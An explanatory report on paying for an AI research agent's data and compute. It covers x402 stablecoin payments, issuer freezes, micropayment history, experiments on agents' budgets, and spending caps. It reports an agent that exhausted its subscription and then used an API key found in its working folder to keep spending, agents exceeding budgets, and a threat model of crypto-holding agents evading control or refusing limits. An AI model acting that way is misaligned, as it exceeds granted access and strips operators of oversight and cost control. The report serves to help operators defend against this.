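For the research agent, the prepaid account is probably the best way to buy data from a regular supplier. The operator chooses the seller once, the deposit limits the loss, and the log records each call. A virtual card suits the processors, if that company charges in advance. x402 is useful when the agent needs a record or two from a seller it will never use again, because opening an account for two cents of data isn't worth the effort. The operator could keep $10 in the wallet for such purchases and have a separate service hold the key.

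An operator who chooses x402 should also save the agent's copy of the messages it exchanges with each seller. The blockchain keeps a permanent public record of every transfer submitted to it, but that record shows the amount and the two account addresses, and nobody can tell from it what the agent bought.

### The argument that nobody can stop an agent with cryptocurrency

The strongest warning against giving agents wallets comes from Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*. They argue that an agent with cryptocurrency can cause kinds of harm that the same agent with ordinary money could not.

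1. People generally have to hold and move ordinary money through institutions such as banks. Those institutions, and the governments above them, can watch payments, halt them and freeze accounts. They have used this to fight money laundering, the financing of terrorism and the exploitation of elderly people.
2. A blockchain has no such institution. To block a payment, someone would need control over most of the computers that maintain the ledger, which is hard to get.
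3. Once the ledger has recorded a payment, nobody can change or reverse it. The same goes for smart contracts, which keep running even if their creator wants them to stop.
4. Anyone can create an address with a pair of cryptographic keys and no proof of identity, and can create as many as they like. Investigators may therefore struggle to tell who controls an address, or whether a person or an agent is behind it.
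5. A smart contract can pay automatically when a condition is met. A supplier doesn't need to trust the buyer or know who it is, which makes it easier for an agent to hire help.
6. Authorities can still act where cryptocurrency meets the rest of the economy, for example at exchanges. But a user can pick an exchange with weak identity checks, spend stablecoins directly or use services that hide where money came from.

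Marino and Juels conclude that an agent which learns to avoid those remaining checks could do harm that is "completely unpreventable". In their example, an agent told to increase its holdings launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Nobody can delete the contract, and it may keep attracting victims after the agent is switched off.

Much of this argument is right, particularly the point about reversal. An agent that sends cryptocurrency to the wrong address has usually lost it, whereas a bank or card company can often correct such a mistake. The argument is also convincing for an agent that holds bitcoin and runs on a network with no single owner, because there is no company to contact about either the money or the agent.

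Most operators are in a much better position than that, because they run the agent on a computer they control and can switch it off. If they also keep a copy of the wallet's key, they can move the remaining money without anyone's help. Marino and Juels recommend safeguards such as spending limits and wallets that need more than one signature, which they say an operator will often have to set up before the agent gets access. The timing matters because an agent that already has sole control of a wallet can refuse the limits.

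A seller can also refuse to deal with the agent. Marino and Juels count the purchase of goods and services among the points where control is sometimes possible. For example, an agent with a million dollars in bitcoin still needs processors to run on, and a company that rents them out can turn it away.

### How Circle can freeze USDC

The claim that nobody can freeze an account is true of bitcoin but not of USDC. This exception matters because USDC is the most common asset in x402 payments, according to Coinbase's *How x402 works*. Marino and Juels acknowledge the exception later in their paper, noting that the companies behind USDC and Tether, the largest stablecoin, can freeze funds selectively.

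USDC's smart contract lets Circle freeze the tokens at any address. Circle controls a role called the "blacklister". When the holder of that role blacklists an address, the contract rejects every transfer to or from it, including the signed authorisations that x402 uses. Circle doesn't need the wallet's key, and the owner cannot opt out. The tokens stay at the address until Circle removes it from the blacklist, so a freeze does not refund a buyer who has already paid.

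In x402, a freeze also works as a refusal, because the facilitator simulates each transfer before the seller does any work, and a transfer from a frozen address fails the simulation. By adding one address to its list of frozen addresses, Circle could stop an agent's wallet from paying any seller in USDC on that blockchain, without needing card issuers or sellers to cooperate.

Circle has sometimes frozen funds quickly. On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that hid the origin of cryptocurrency, and Circle froze about $75,000 in USDC at the listed addresses the same day. In July 2023 more than $100 million left Multichain, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, in a suspected theft. Circle froze about $63 million of it within roughly two days.

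That is quick for a financial institution but too slow to stop a purchase. The authorisation in the x402 example expires after 65 seconds. At one call a second, the research agent would spend its $600 in under 17 hours, so a freeze on the second day would come after the wallet was empty. An agent or thief trying to keep the money could also exchange USDC in a single transaction for ether, which has no issuer to freeze it.

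An operator can't order a freeze either. Circle's policy is to block an address when the law requires it or when the security of USDC is at risk, and an agent buying the wrong dataset meets neither condition. Freezes would be most useful to governments and Circle against an agent that kept a large balance in USDC and attracted the authorities' attention.

Marino and Juels respond to the point about freezing by noting that money launderers increasingly use stablecoins even though issuers can freeze them. This is good evidence that the power to freeze catches only some of the people it is meant for. But nobody has even that power over bitcoin, so an operator who wants an outside party to have some authority over an agent's wallet has a reason to fund the wallet with USDC and prevent the agent from exchanging it for anything else.

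### How much money moves through x402

Published figures for x402 show a large number of payments with a small total value. Stablecoin Insider's *How to Price an x402 API in USDC* cites the protocol's own figures of 75.41 million transactions worth $24.24 million in the 30 days to 24 August 2026. The same dollar figure was already circulating in June, so the website may not have updated it. Coinbase reports that its facilitator alone has handled more than 100 million transactions, worth $28 million, since it started.

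The most careful count is in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which covers Base, the blockchain that Coinbase launched and the main one for x402. It found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026, an average of about 32 cents each. A rougher count on another blockchain, Solana, added 49.5 million payments worth $9 million. Together, the two counts average about 20 million payments every 30 days, roughly a quarter of the headline rate for August. Either use grew very quickly over the summer or the headline rate is unreliable.

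Ling and colleagues then asked how many of the payments on Base went between different parties. They traced where each wallet's money had come from and where the recipient sent it next, and grouped wallets that appeared to be linked. In 21.2% of payments, a wallet provably paid itself or all the money provably stayed inside a closed group. Another 63.8% were between wallets in the same linked group. Only 15% went to someone outside the payer's group.

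In November 2025, three wallets made a total of 27 million payments to themselves, and all three stopped within the same two seconds. An operator called lnpay had 337 wallets make 31.6 million payments to a single address, which later sent 98% of the money back to where it came from. Inflating the payment count this way is cheap because facilitators pay the blockchain fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that all 136.7 million payments cost about $356,000 in fees, or around a quarter of a cent each.

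The amount of real commerce therefore lies somewhere within a wide range. At most $20.3 million of the $44.1 million was not provably circular. Only $187,861, less than half a percent of the total, demonstrably went from outside a linked group to a service listed in Coinbase's public catalogue. The true figure is probably higher, because sellers don't have to list themselves and some linked wallets may belong to companies that manage money for real customers. Forkast's *The x402 Foundation Activated a 27-Year-Old Internet Code* reports a similar finding from the data company Artemis Analytics, that over 95% of the activity was not an exchange between a buyer and a seller.

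Speculation explains part of x402's traffic. According to crypto.news' *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*, Chainalysis traced a sharp rise in transactions to the launch of a token called PING. Chainalysis also found that by early 2026 payments above $1 made up about 95% of the value, so most of the money did not go to the tiny purchases that people usually recommend x402 for.

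Even a perfect count of honest payments would not show how many came from AI agents. The blockchain records an address and a signature, which are the same kind whether a person, a simple script or an agent makes the payment. It also doesn't record the exchange of web messages that makes a payment an x402 payment, so Ling and colleagues had to look for USDC transfers in which a known facilitator had submitted a signed authorisation. Without the list of facilitators, they would have counted only 3.6 million more payments, but the total value would have been $772 million, more than 17 times as high.

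The usual signs of fake trading don't help much either. Investigators look for identical amounts, regular timing and many wallets funded from one source. A real company running a hundred research agents would show all three signs, because its agents would pay one cent for each call, around the clock, from wallets the company had funded.

Public registers of agents may not offer a way round this. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined one with more than 170,000 entries across three blockchains and found that most were placeholders. Between 3% and 15% of the entries, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and at least one working service.

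Blockchain counts of agent payments can also be too low. Coinbase lets sellers combine thousands of payments into one blockchain transaction, and Circle has a similar service that settles only the net amounts between buyers and sellers. As more sellers use these services, the blockchain will show a smaller share of agents' payments. A better estimate would have to come from wallet companies and sellers, who know more about their customers than the blockchain shows.

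## Choosing how to charge: per-call prices, flat fees and the failure of micropayments

An operator who has picked a payment method still has to decide what each payment covers. The research agent could pay a cent for every call, pay one monthly fee, or draw each cent from a deposit. Companies faced much the same choice in the 1990s, when several built systems for micropayments, payments of a few cents or less made at the moment of purchase. None became a normal way to buy things online. The usual explanation is that people dislike stopping to think about a tiny purchase. But people also review purchases by stopping to think, so the failure matters to an operator who wants purchases reviewed.

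### Millicent's prepaid scrip

The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation developed a payment system called Millicent. In *The Millicent Protocol for Inexpensive Electronic Commerce* (1995), Glassman, Manasse and colleagues blamed fees for the lack of cheap goods online. Other internet payment systems charged several cents plus a percentage per transaction, which suited purchases of $5 or $10 and up.

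A Millicent customer opened an account with a broker, such as a bank or an internet provider, and used an ordinary payment method to buy the broker's scrip, a kind of digital money. To read a newspaper, the customer exchanged some of this scrip for scrip that worked only at that newspaper. Each piece carried a value, a serial number, an expiry date and a code calculated from the rest of the scrip and a secret that the newspaper knew. The newspaper recalculated the code to check that nobody had altered the scrip, then looked up the serial number to check that nobody had spent it before. It didn't need to contact a bank, which kept the cost down.

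A customer with $1 of the newspaper's scrip could buy a two-cent article and get back new scrip worth 98 cents. An early version of the seller's software handled about 1,000 requests a second, and the designers considered the system suitable for prices as low as a tenth of a cent.

Millicent's security depended on customers holding only small amounts. Glassman and colleagues expected people to hold a few dollars of scrip and treat it like pocket change. A customer who didn't get the goods would complain, and brokers would drop sellers who attracted too many complaints.

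Millicent would have suited an agent rather well. An agent holding $5 of one seller's scrip can lose at most $5, and can spend it only with that seller and before it expires. An x402 wallet has these limits only if the operator adds them.

### What became of DigiCash

DigiCash, founded by the cryptographer David Chaum, sold a system of anonymous digital coins called eCash. Its only American licensee was Mark Twain Bank of St. Louis. According to American Banker's *electronic commerce bankrupt digicash to seek financing new allies*, the bank ended its three-year trial in September 1998. Its 5,000 eCash customers together held "significantly less" than $100,000, an average of under $20 each. DigiCash filed for bankruptcy protection soon afterwards.

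The trials elsewhere were also small. American Banker's *Digicash Idea Finds New Life in More Flexible eCash* reports 30,000 active accounts and 300 online merchants across several countries. A group of entrepreneurs bought the patents and software and founded eCash Technologies. According to American Banker's *The Tech Scene*, the company later sold a payment system based on conventional methods instead of anonymous coins.

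DigiCash's failure is only weak evidence that people hate deciding about small purchases. Mercantile's Larry Kirschner said customers were already comfortable using credit cards online, which left little reason to open an eCash account. Few American banks supported eCash, either.

DSHR's Blog's *MilliCent* (2021) offers another explanation for the failure of micropayments as a whole. Readers disliked both micropayments and advertisements, but websites chose between them, and advertising required no action from the reader. This is more encouraging for agent payments, since a seller of data probably earns little by showing advertisements to a program.

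### Szabo's argument about the effort of deciding

The computer scientist Nick Szabo thought that the designers of micropayment systems were trying to reduce the wrong cost. In *Micropayments and Mental Transaction Costs* (1999), he assumed that the payment system cost nothing and argued that the effort of deciding whether to buy, which he called the mental transaction cost, would still prevent very small purchases.

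Szabo gives three reasons why deciding what to buy takes effort. Buyers don't know exactly what they will earn or want later, so they can't be sure what they can afford now. They often can't observe the quality they care about, so they have to guess, as when they judge an apple's taste by its colour. They also have far more alternatives than they can compare. If a buyer's time is valued at what they could have earned in it, comparing a large and varied set of cheap goods can cost more than the goods themselves. The effort of deciding therefore sets the smallest workable price. Sellers of goods worth less than that do better to sell them in bundles large enough to be worth a decision.

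The research agent buys its data through 20,000 calls at $0.01 each, for a total of $200. If a person checks each call for ten seconds, the checking takes 55.6 hours. At $60 an hour, that costs about $3,333, or nearly 17 cents for each one-cent call.

A check saves money only when the price multiplied by the chance that the reviewer will refuse the purchase is more than about 17 cents. If the reviewer would refuse one purchase in ten, the smallest price worth checking is about $1.67. Checking a $30 block of ten processor-hours saves money if more than one block in 180 is a mistake. This calculation counts only wasted money, so a one-cent record could still be worth checking if it contained something the agent shouldn't have.

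Clay Shirky, a writer on the internet, gave a blunt argument against micropayments in 2000: "Users hate them." *Essay backup*, by Kling, quotes a passage in which Shirky argues that people will approve a transaction without thinking only if it is free. If so, lowering a price does not remove the effort of deciding until the price reaches zero.

### Odlyzko on bundles, anonymity and flat rates

Andrew Odlyzko, who co-invented a micropayment scheme in 1996, expected such schemes to stay marginal. *The case against micropayments* (Odlyzko, 2003) gives several economic reasons, starting with the profits from selling things together.

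Suppose one customer would pay $100 for a word processor and $40 for a spreadsheet, and another would pay the reverse. A seller who charges $100 for each program sells one to each customer and takes in $200. If the seller instead bundles the two programs for $140, both customers buy the bundle and the seller takes in $280. Odlyzko gives the real example of Microsoft Office, which typically sold for about half the combined price of its parts.

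Supporters of micropayments advertised anonymity as a benefit, but it also hindered adoption. Governments worried about money laundering and tax evasion, and sellers wanted to know who their customers were so that they could charge them different prices.

People will also pay extra to avoid a meter. One AOL customer complained of being cheated by the hourly charge for internet access, although the flat rate of $19.95 a month would have cost them more. AOL switched to flat pricing in autumn 1996, and subscribers' average time online tripled over the next year. The scientific publisher Elsevier tested several ways of charging for journal articles in a trial called PEAK, and concluded that charging per article caused "an inhibition on use or a concern about exceeding some budget allocation". Odlyzko's rule of thumb is that use rises by 50 to 200 percent when sellers replace metered prices with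 a flat rate.

Replacing people with agents weakens some of these reasons more than others. An agent may not mind metered pricing, but the bundle in the example earns more because the two customers value the programs differently, which doesn't depend on how they feel about being metered. Sellers may therefore still prefer subscriptions even when their customers' agents could easily pay per call.

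### The hesitation was also a review

If use rises by 50 to 200 percent when a flat fee replaces per-unit prices, as Odlyzko's figures indicate, then between a third and two thirds of flat-rate use would not have happened under per-unit prices. People paying by the unit had to decide whether the next hour or article was worth the price, and they often decided it wasn't. Sellers lost business as a result, but an operator who wants to limit what an agent acquires may want this check.

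Metering was a crude check, though, because it made people use less without necessarily making them choose better. The PEAK readers were probably avoiding useful articles as well as useless ones, and AOL's customer had miscalculated.

It also worked only because the person who wanted the article saw the price. An agent's operator usually sees the price later, if at all.

### Whether agents remove the cost of deciding

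Many arguments for agent payments repeat Millicent's diagnosis. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) presents stablecoin payments through x402 as a way to avoid fixed card fees. This addresses the fee, but Szabo had already assumed the fee was zero. Proponents also often claim that agents remove the effort of deciding, because an agent can make 20,000 decisions without getting tired.

Szabo answered this claim in the 1990s, when people were already proposing "intelligent agents" as the solution. Someone other than the customer programs the agent, so the customer has to find out whether it serves them or the seller, which may be at least as hard as reading the whole bill. The customer would also have to tell the agent what to buy, and people often can't describe their preferences until they see the goods.

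A shorter bill doesn't solve the problem. Szabo's earlier essay, *The Mental Accounting Barrier to Micropayments*, warns that summaries allow "salami frauds", in which a seller spreads many small false charges across its customers. If the data company added 400 false calls to the research agent's bill, the summary would show only "20,000 calls, $200" and the operator would lose $4. With 10,000 such customers, the company would gain $40,000. A full list of 20,000 calls could hide the false charges just as well, because nobody would read it.

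Language models have weakened part of this argument, Szabo's view that for most products, software couldn't judge quality or what the buyer wanted. An operator can now describe the data it wants in ordinary sentences, and a model can often tell whether a record is relevant. But the operator still has to find out whether even a capable agent has judged well.

A separate program can do part of that job at almost no cost. It can record every request the agent sends and match that record against the seller's bill to find the 400 false calls, but it can't tell whether the other 19,600 were useful.

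The operator can look for useless calls by checking a random sample. If a fifth of the calls were useless, checking 14 would give about a 96% chance of finding at least one. The check would take under two and a half minutes and cost $2.33, compared with $40 of waste. Checking for rarer problems is much harder to justify. If only 2% of the calls were useless, the operator would need to check about 150 to have a 95% chance of finding one. That would cost $25, and the waste would be $4. The operator should probably accept that loss, as Szabo thinks people reasonably do with small errors on an electricity bill.

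When a product is simple, automation can reduce the effort of making buying decisions. On the blog Unenumerated, Szabo described a Californian trial in 2006 that raised electricity prices when demand was high. Customers with thermostats that responded to the price saved twice as much energy as customers without them. In Szabo's example, the owner chooses 72 degrees Fahrenheit when power costs 9 cents a kilowatt-hour, 74 degrees at 22 cents and 77 degrees at 60 cents. The thermostat then adjusts the temperature as the price changes, and the owner can easily tell whether it is working.

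Processor time is fairly similar to electricity. The research agent's operator could allow eight processors at $2 an hour, four at $3 and none above $5, and enforce those limits outside the agent. Setting such limits for data is harder, because two records at the same price can differ completely in value.

### Experiments on agents that know prices and budgets

Metering may not restrain agents as it does people, who hesitate over prices. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, prices could change what agents did, but not reliably.

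*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect. Its agents attempted 765 tasks, each with a budget of 50 units and 20 tools at invented prices of 5 to 50 units per call. Some agents received no cost information, while others received the prices and updates on their spending. This information cut the average cost per task from 102.1 to 43.4 units for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 145.8 to 38.1 for GPT-5 nano. The informed agents chose somewhat cheaper tools, but most of the saving came from making fewer calls.

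They also solved more tasks within the budget. Even so, GPT-4.1 mini overspent on 32.8% of tasks and GPT-5 nano on 12.4%. When software outside the agent blocked unaffordable calls, overspending fell to zero.

Other tests suggest that agents often spend on the wrong things. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that seven models responded unevenly to information about cost and frequently broke explicit budgets. In one test, models described people, places and other subjects. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without web search. When it could choose whether to search, it did so for 32% of the questions, and its score was still 0.85. Searching for the right 39% would have raised its score to 0.94.

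A bigger budget can also lead agents to spend wastefully. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) offers agents both cheap evidence and an expensive research tool. On tasks where the cheap evidence was enough, Gemini used the expensive tool 1.4% of the time on a tight budget and 19.4% on a loose one. On tasks that needed the expensive tool, GPT-5.4 used it in only 3 of 115 attempts, even with a budget twice as large as necessary.

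The wording of a budget also affects how well agents keep to it. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tested 22 agent set-ups on shopping tasks and found that 85% of answers stayed within a stated maximum. When the customer asked to spend "around" an amount, only 49% came close enough, and the agent had often spent too little in the rest. An operator should therefore state a maximum and still expect some agents to exceed it.

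Studies have found conflicting results from showing an agent its remaining budget. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches per question whether its limit was 30 or 100. They then added a display of the calls used and remaining, with advice on how to use them. In a test of coding agents limited to 50 calls, this raised the share of tasks solved from 36.8% to 55.4%, with almost no change in the number of calls. With larger budgets, the display helped agents use calls they would otherwise have left unused.

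*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling an agent its limit makes any difference. The researchers asked an open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, to repair short programs. Some runs had a budget of 1,532 tokens, and in some of those the software stopped the agent before it could exceed it. The researchers also included a placebo, a neutral sentence about the task being part of a batch, in case adding any sentence changed the results.

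| What the agent read | Did the software enforce the limit? | Average tokens per run | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a budget | No | 10,088 | 73.5% |
| The budget | No | 9,281 | 76.5% |
| Nothing about a budget | Yes | 630 | 53.5% |
| The neutral sentence | Yes | 602 | 60.7% |
| The budget | Yes | 609 | 57.9% |

An agent that knew its budget but was not held to it used six times the budgeted amount. Enforcing the budget cut the tokens used per solved task roughly twelvefold but lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points. Telling the agent about the enforced budget did no better than giving it a neutral sentence.

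The two experiments' results may differ because an agent can count its tool calls but can't easily count its tokens. Nabi and colleagues raise this explanation for further testing. The display also came with advice, and the coding test had no placebo, but its gain of 18.6 points is much larger than the 7.2 points that the neutral sentence produced.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation, about 0.35, between how capable an agent was and how well it judged its remaining budget. Newer models may handle budgets better than the ones in these tests, but it would be unwise to assume so. Telling the research agent its prices and balance costs almost nothing and may save money, but the limit has to be somewhere the agent can't ignore it.

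### What each form of pricing shows and limits

Szabo's remarks on customers who let somebody else do their buying can also be applied to AI agents. A flat fee limits what the customer can lose if the agent overuses a service, but not what the supplier can lose. A price per unit with a fixed ceiling works like a phone card, which stops working when the credit runs out.

Suppose the data company offers the research agent a choice between a cent per call, billed at the end of the month, unlimited calls for $200 a month, and a $200 deposit from which the company deducts a cent per call. A fault then makes the agent send one call a second for 30 days, or 2,592,000 calls.

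| | Per call, billed later | Flat fee | Per call from a deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator pays | $25,920 | $200 | $200 |
| Records the agent gets | 2,592,000 | 2,592,000 | 20,000 |
| What the payment record shows | The number of calls, after the month ends | One payment, whatever the use | The falling balance and each deduction |
| What stops the agent | Nothing, unless someone sets a ceiling | Only the seller's own limits | The empty balance, after 5 hours and 33 minutes |

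Under the flat fee, the fault costs the operator nothing extra, but the fee doesn't limit how much the agent acquires. The operator may not even notice the fault, since the bill is the same as in a normal month. Per-call billing makes the fault obvious, but only after it has become expensive. Of the three offers, only the deposit limits both what the operator spends and how much data the agent acquires.

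A deposit also protects the rest of the budget. Szabo notes that a ceiling on one good leaves the buyer at risk of running out of that good, but prevents spending on it from using up the money for others. If the research agent wastes its whole data deposit, it still has $400 for processors. The operator has to decide how large each deposit should be.

### When to choose each

For most paid data, the operator should choose a price per call and pay from a deposit. The agent can then make thousands of small purchases without asking, while the operator approves a $200 deposit once and can check a sample of the calls before adding more. This is close to what Millicent offered, and it spares people from having to think about each cent, which was their problem with micropayments.

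A flat fee is better when the agent will use a service heavily and no amount of use would worry the operator, as with a dictionary or public weather records. At these prices, the flat fee is cheaper above 20,000 calls a month. The operator should ask the seller for a daily limit and a usage log, because flat payments won't show how much the agent uses the service. A flat fee would be a poor choice for processors, since an agent with a fault or a bad goal could run them day and night at no extra charge.

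For one-off purchases, the agent can still pay per call from a small x402 wallet. The operator should buy processor time in advance in $30 blocks, since each block costs enough to make it worthwhile for a person to review the purchase.

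## Setting prepaid balances and spending caps

A $200 data deposit limits the research agent's spending to $200 only if the seller stops serving it when the money runs out and the balance isn't topped up automatically. Spending caps depend on more conditions of this kind. An operator should work out how much it would cost if each condition failed before choosing the size of a deposit or cap.

### How much a prepaid balance can lose

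It is safest if the seller deducts the price before delivering anything and refuses the request when the balance is too small, because the agent then can't spend more than its balance. Kiro, a coding agent, sells prepaid credit in packs starting at $5. Kiro's *Set a cap on overage spend, or pre-pay for it* presents these packs as an alternative to running up charges that are billed later.

A seller can easily charge in advance when every record costs a cent, but this is harder for an AI model's answer, because the seller charges by the token and can't know the answer's length until the model finishes. In *How to set organization usage limits?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user warns that a prepaid OpenAI balance can stay negative for hours before the service shuts off. This is one user's report, but it is a good reason to ask a seller when it deducts the money.

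A seller can enforce a spending cap by checking the highest possible price of a purchase before accepting it. AWS's *Amazon Braket introduces spending limits feature for quantum processing units* (2025) describes something close to this for the quantum computers that AWS rents out. Before creating a task, Braket checks whether it would exceed what remains of the customer's limit, and rejects it if so.

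Automatic top-ups are a more common problem. Anthropic, for example, calls them "auto-reload". Suppose the data company adds $50 whenever the research agent's balance drops below $20, and a fault makes the agent buy one record a second from Friday evening to Sunday evening. The agent spends $1,728 over those 48 hours, with 31 top-ups charged to the operator's card. A limit on top-ups would prevent this. For credit that customers use beyond their subscriptions, Anthropic lists a monthly spending cap as a separate setting from auto-reload, so an operator who turns on auto-reload should also set the cap.

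### A formula for exposure

An operator can estimate the exposure of most balances and caps with one formula:

**E = n × w × (L + r × d + q × p)**

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E | Exposure, in dollars |
| n | The number of separate allowances the agent can use, such as one for each copy of it |
| w | The number of budget periods in which it can spend before someone stops it |
| L | The limit: the amount of the cap, or the balance plus any automatic top-ups |
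| r | The rate of spending when the agent reaches the limit, in dollars an hour |
| d | The delay, in hours, between reaching the limit and the moment new spending stops |
| q | The number of requests still running at that moment |
| p | The most that each of those requests can cost |

For a $200 deposit with a seller that charges first, n and w are 1, L is $200 and the other terms are zero, so the exposure is $200.

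When the allowances differ, the operator calculates each one and adds them up. The research agent's $200 deposit, a $400 card limit for processors and a $10 x402 wallet total $610, so spending could exceed the $600 monthly budget by $10 even if every limit works.

### Resets, copies, delays and requests in progress

If a daily spending cap resets at midnight, an agent can spend twice the cap within minutes. Under a cap of $20 a day, which seems to suit a budget of $600 a month, it can spend $20 at 23:58 and another $20 at 00:02, so w is 2 in the formula.

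A rolling window fixes this by always counting spending over the previous 24 hours. Cloudflare's *Spend limits* describes both kinds of window for AI Gateway, a service that passes an operator's requests on to model companies. A rolling window still allows $600 over 30 days, but it gives the operator more time to notice a fault.

Monthly resets allow larger bursts of spending. A $600 monthly cap permits $1,200 of spending around the end of the month, $600 just before the reset and $600 just after. If the service resumes automatically on the 1st, a faulty program that is still running will start spending again.

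Ten copies of the research agent, each with a $20 daily cap, can spend $200 a day, or $400 within a short period around midnight, when the caps reset. If the agent can start new copies of itself, the number of copies isn't fixed, and a cap on each one does little to limit total spending. The operator needs one cap that all the copies share. In Cloudflare's gateway, agents covered by a rule share one budget unless the rule splits spending by agent, which gives each its own.

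Delay is expensive when the agent spends quickly. Fifty rented machines at $3 an hour cost $150 an hour, so if a billing alert arrives eight hours late, they cost $1,200 in the meantime. If the alert arrives at 2 a.m. and the operator reads it at 8 a.m., they cost another $900. The delay has to include the time a person takes to respond, unless the machines stop automatically.

Requests in progress can push spending past a cap even when the agent is working properly. Cloudflare's gateway checks recorded spending before it forwards a request, but adds that request's cost only after the request finishes. If an agent has spent $19 of a $20 limit and sends 50 requests at once, each costing $3, the gateway forwards all 50 and the total reaches $169. Cloudflare says only that a burst can "briefly exceed the limit". The size of the excess depends on how many requests the agent can send at once.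 If the operator allowed two at a time, the total could not go above $26.

### Alerts and hard stops

An alert notifies the operator but leaves the service running, while a hard stop blocks further use. Companies use words like "budget" and "limit" for both, so the operator has to check what happens when spending reaches the set amount.

According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, requests continue as normal after an alert, but after a hard limit is reached they return an error until someone raises the limit or the next month begins. A monthly limit stops requests only if the customer also turns on the "Enforce a hard limit" setting.

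AWS Budgets mainly sends alerts. Its figures update up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart, and AWS warns that costs can pass the threshold before the notification goes out. In 12 hours, the fifty machines would cost $1,800. Customers can also set AWS Budgets to block the creation of new resources, but this relies on the same delayed figures and leaves the fifty existing machines running. For an earlier signal, InfoQ recommends AWS's activity log, which records when a machine launches within minutes, long before its cost appears in the billing data.

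AWS now has a hard spending cap as well, announced on 16 September 2026 (Willison, 2026, *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*). AWS pauses a whole project when it reaches its monthly limit, which can be as low as $20 (AWS, *Create a spend limit in Amazon Settings*). Only a limited number of customers have access so far.

Google Cloud made its spend caps generally available in November 2026, but InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026) reports that they cover only four services. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* states that rented machines and storage keep running and costing money after a cap is reached. If the research agent rented its processors as ordinary Google machines, the caps would not stop those machines.

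The table gives the position in late 2026.

| Service | Alerts | Hard stop | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Budgets | Yes | No, though it can block new resources | Figures update every 8 to 12 hours |
| AWS spend limits | At 50%, 75% and 90%, or when the forecast is too high | Pauses the project | No figure given |
| Google Cloud spend caps | At 50%, 80% and 100% | Pauses one service in one project, for Gemini, Agent Platform, Cloud Run or Cloud Run functions | Not instant; the customer pays the excess |
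| OpenAI | At amounts the customer chooses | Refuses requests, if the customer turns enforcement on | Not instant; spending can "slightly exceed" the limit |
| Cloudflare AI Gateway | Spending appears on a dashboard | Refuses requests or switches to a cheaper model | Simultaneous requests can exceed the limit |

Google acts on estimates of costs as they arise rather than waiting for final bills, which can take more than a day. PPC Land reports a delay of about ten minutes for Gemini projects. It also describes a developer whose charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes. At that rate, a ten-minute delay would add about $100.

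When an operator lifts one of Google's spending caps by hand, it won't trigger again that month unless they also raise its amount. An operator who lifts a cap on the 5th to let one job finish may unexpectedly have no cap until the 1st of the next month.

The agent also mustn't be able to change its own cap. Google makes changing the cap a separate permission, which the operator can withhold. Mercury, which provides business accounts, offers cards for agents. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) reports that the company using the card sets the budget and the permitted sellers, and that an agent cannot raise its own limit.

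### An agent that found another way to pay

In July 2026 a developer used ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on a subscription to analyse a large collection of images and videos. Their instructions were to keep working until they finished. The developer's account, *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, describes what one session did when its allowance ran out.

The agent wrote programs that called OpenAI's pay-per-use service directly, using a key that normally served the developer's application. The key was in a settings file in the agent's working folder. In one day the programs made 1,917 requests and ran up about $453 in charges. Three automatic top-ups during the incident charged the developer's card $329.25. The programs could also use Google's Gemini, and the developer's Google account was charged too, but the developer couldn't separate those charges from the ones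 for the application's normal use.

The developer had set a $600 monthly limit, alerts at 80% and 100%, and a $600 monthly cap on top-ups, but OpenAI's bill for July was $812.47. The developer concluded that the limit had only triggered notifications and had not blocked further spending. This is plausible, because entering a limit and enforcing it are separate steps in OpenAI's current documentation. Other customers had complained earlier. In *Project limits not being respected*, a forum user reports that OpenAI's support staff confirmed that project limits only sent notifications. In *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, another user reports a bill of $1,800 under a $1,000 cap.

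This is a single case, but the developer supports it with a billing export and excerpts from the session's log. It is a fairly direct example of the danger that an agent will look elsewhere when its budget runs out. The limit stopped the agent from using the subscription, but the agent could still reach at least two other allowances that nobody had counted. Keeping the key out of that folder would have prevented the charges, and turning off automatic top-ups would at least have limited them.

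An end date may do little to limit an agent's spending without a cap. In *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026), the agent tells the network's volunteers that its AWS key will expire the following week. If its $6,531.30 bill built up evenly over 24 hours, the agent was spending about $272 an hour. A full week at that rate would have cost about $45,700.

Spending can exceed a budget over months as well as hours. TechSpot reports that Amazon's $1.8 million project went 860% over budget, which puts the original budget at about $187,500. Even a hard stop at twice that amount would have saved about $1.4 million.

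### When to cap hours, machines or accounts

A dollar cap is a poor way to limit what an agent acquires, because prices change. At $3 an hour, $600 buys 200 hours of processor time. If the price falls to $1.50, or the agent finds a seller who charges that, the same $600 buys 400 hours, and the operator's bill still looks normal.

Google's caps avoid part of this problem, perhaps by accident, because they count spending at list prices, before discounts and credits. A customer with a 50% discount would reach a $600 cap after paying $300. The discount therefore would not let the agent use more, although a cut in the list price would.

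An operator who cares about the total amount of computing should cap hours and specify the type of processor, since an hour on a newer chip can do far more work. AWS's *Amazon Quick now supports per-user resource limits* (2026) describes a workplace product that lets administrators limit each user's agent hours and storage. AWS presents these limits as a way to control costs, but they restrict the resources directly.

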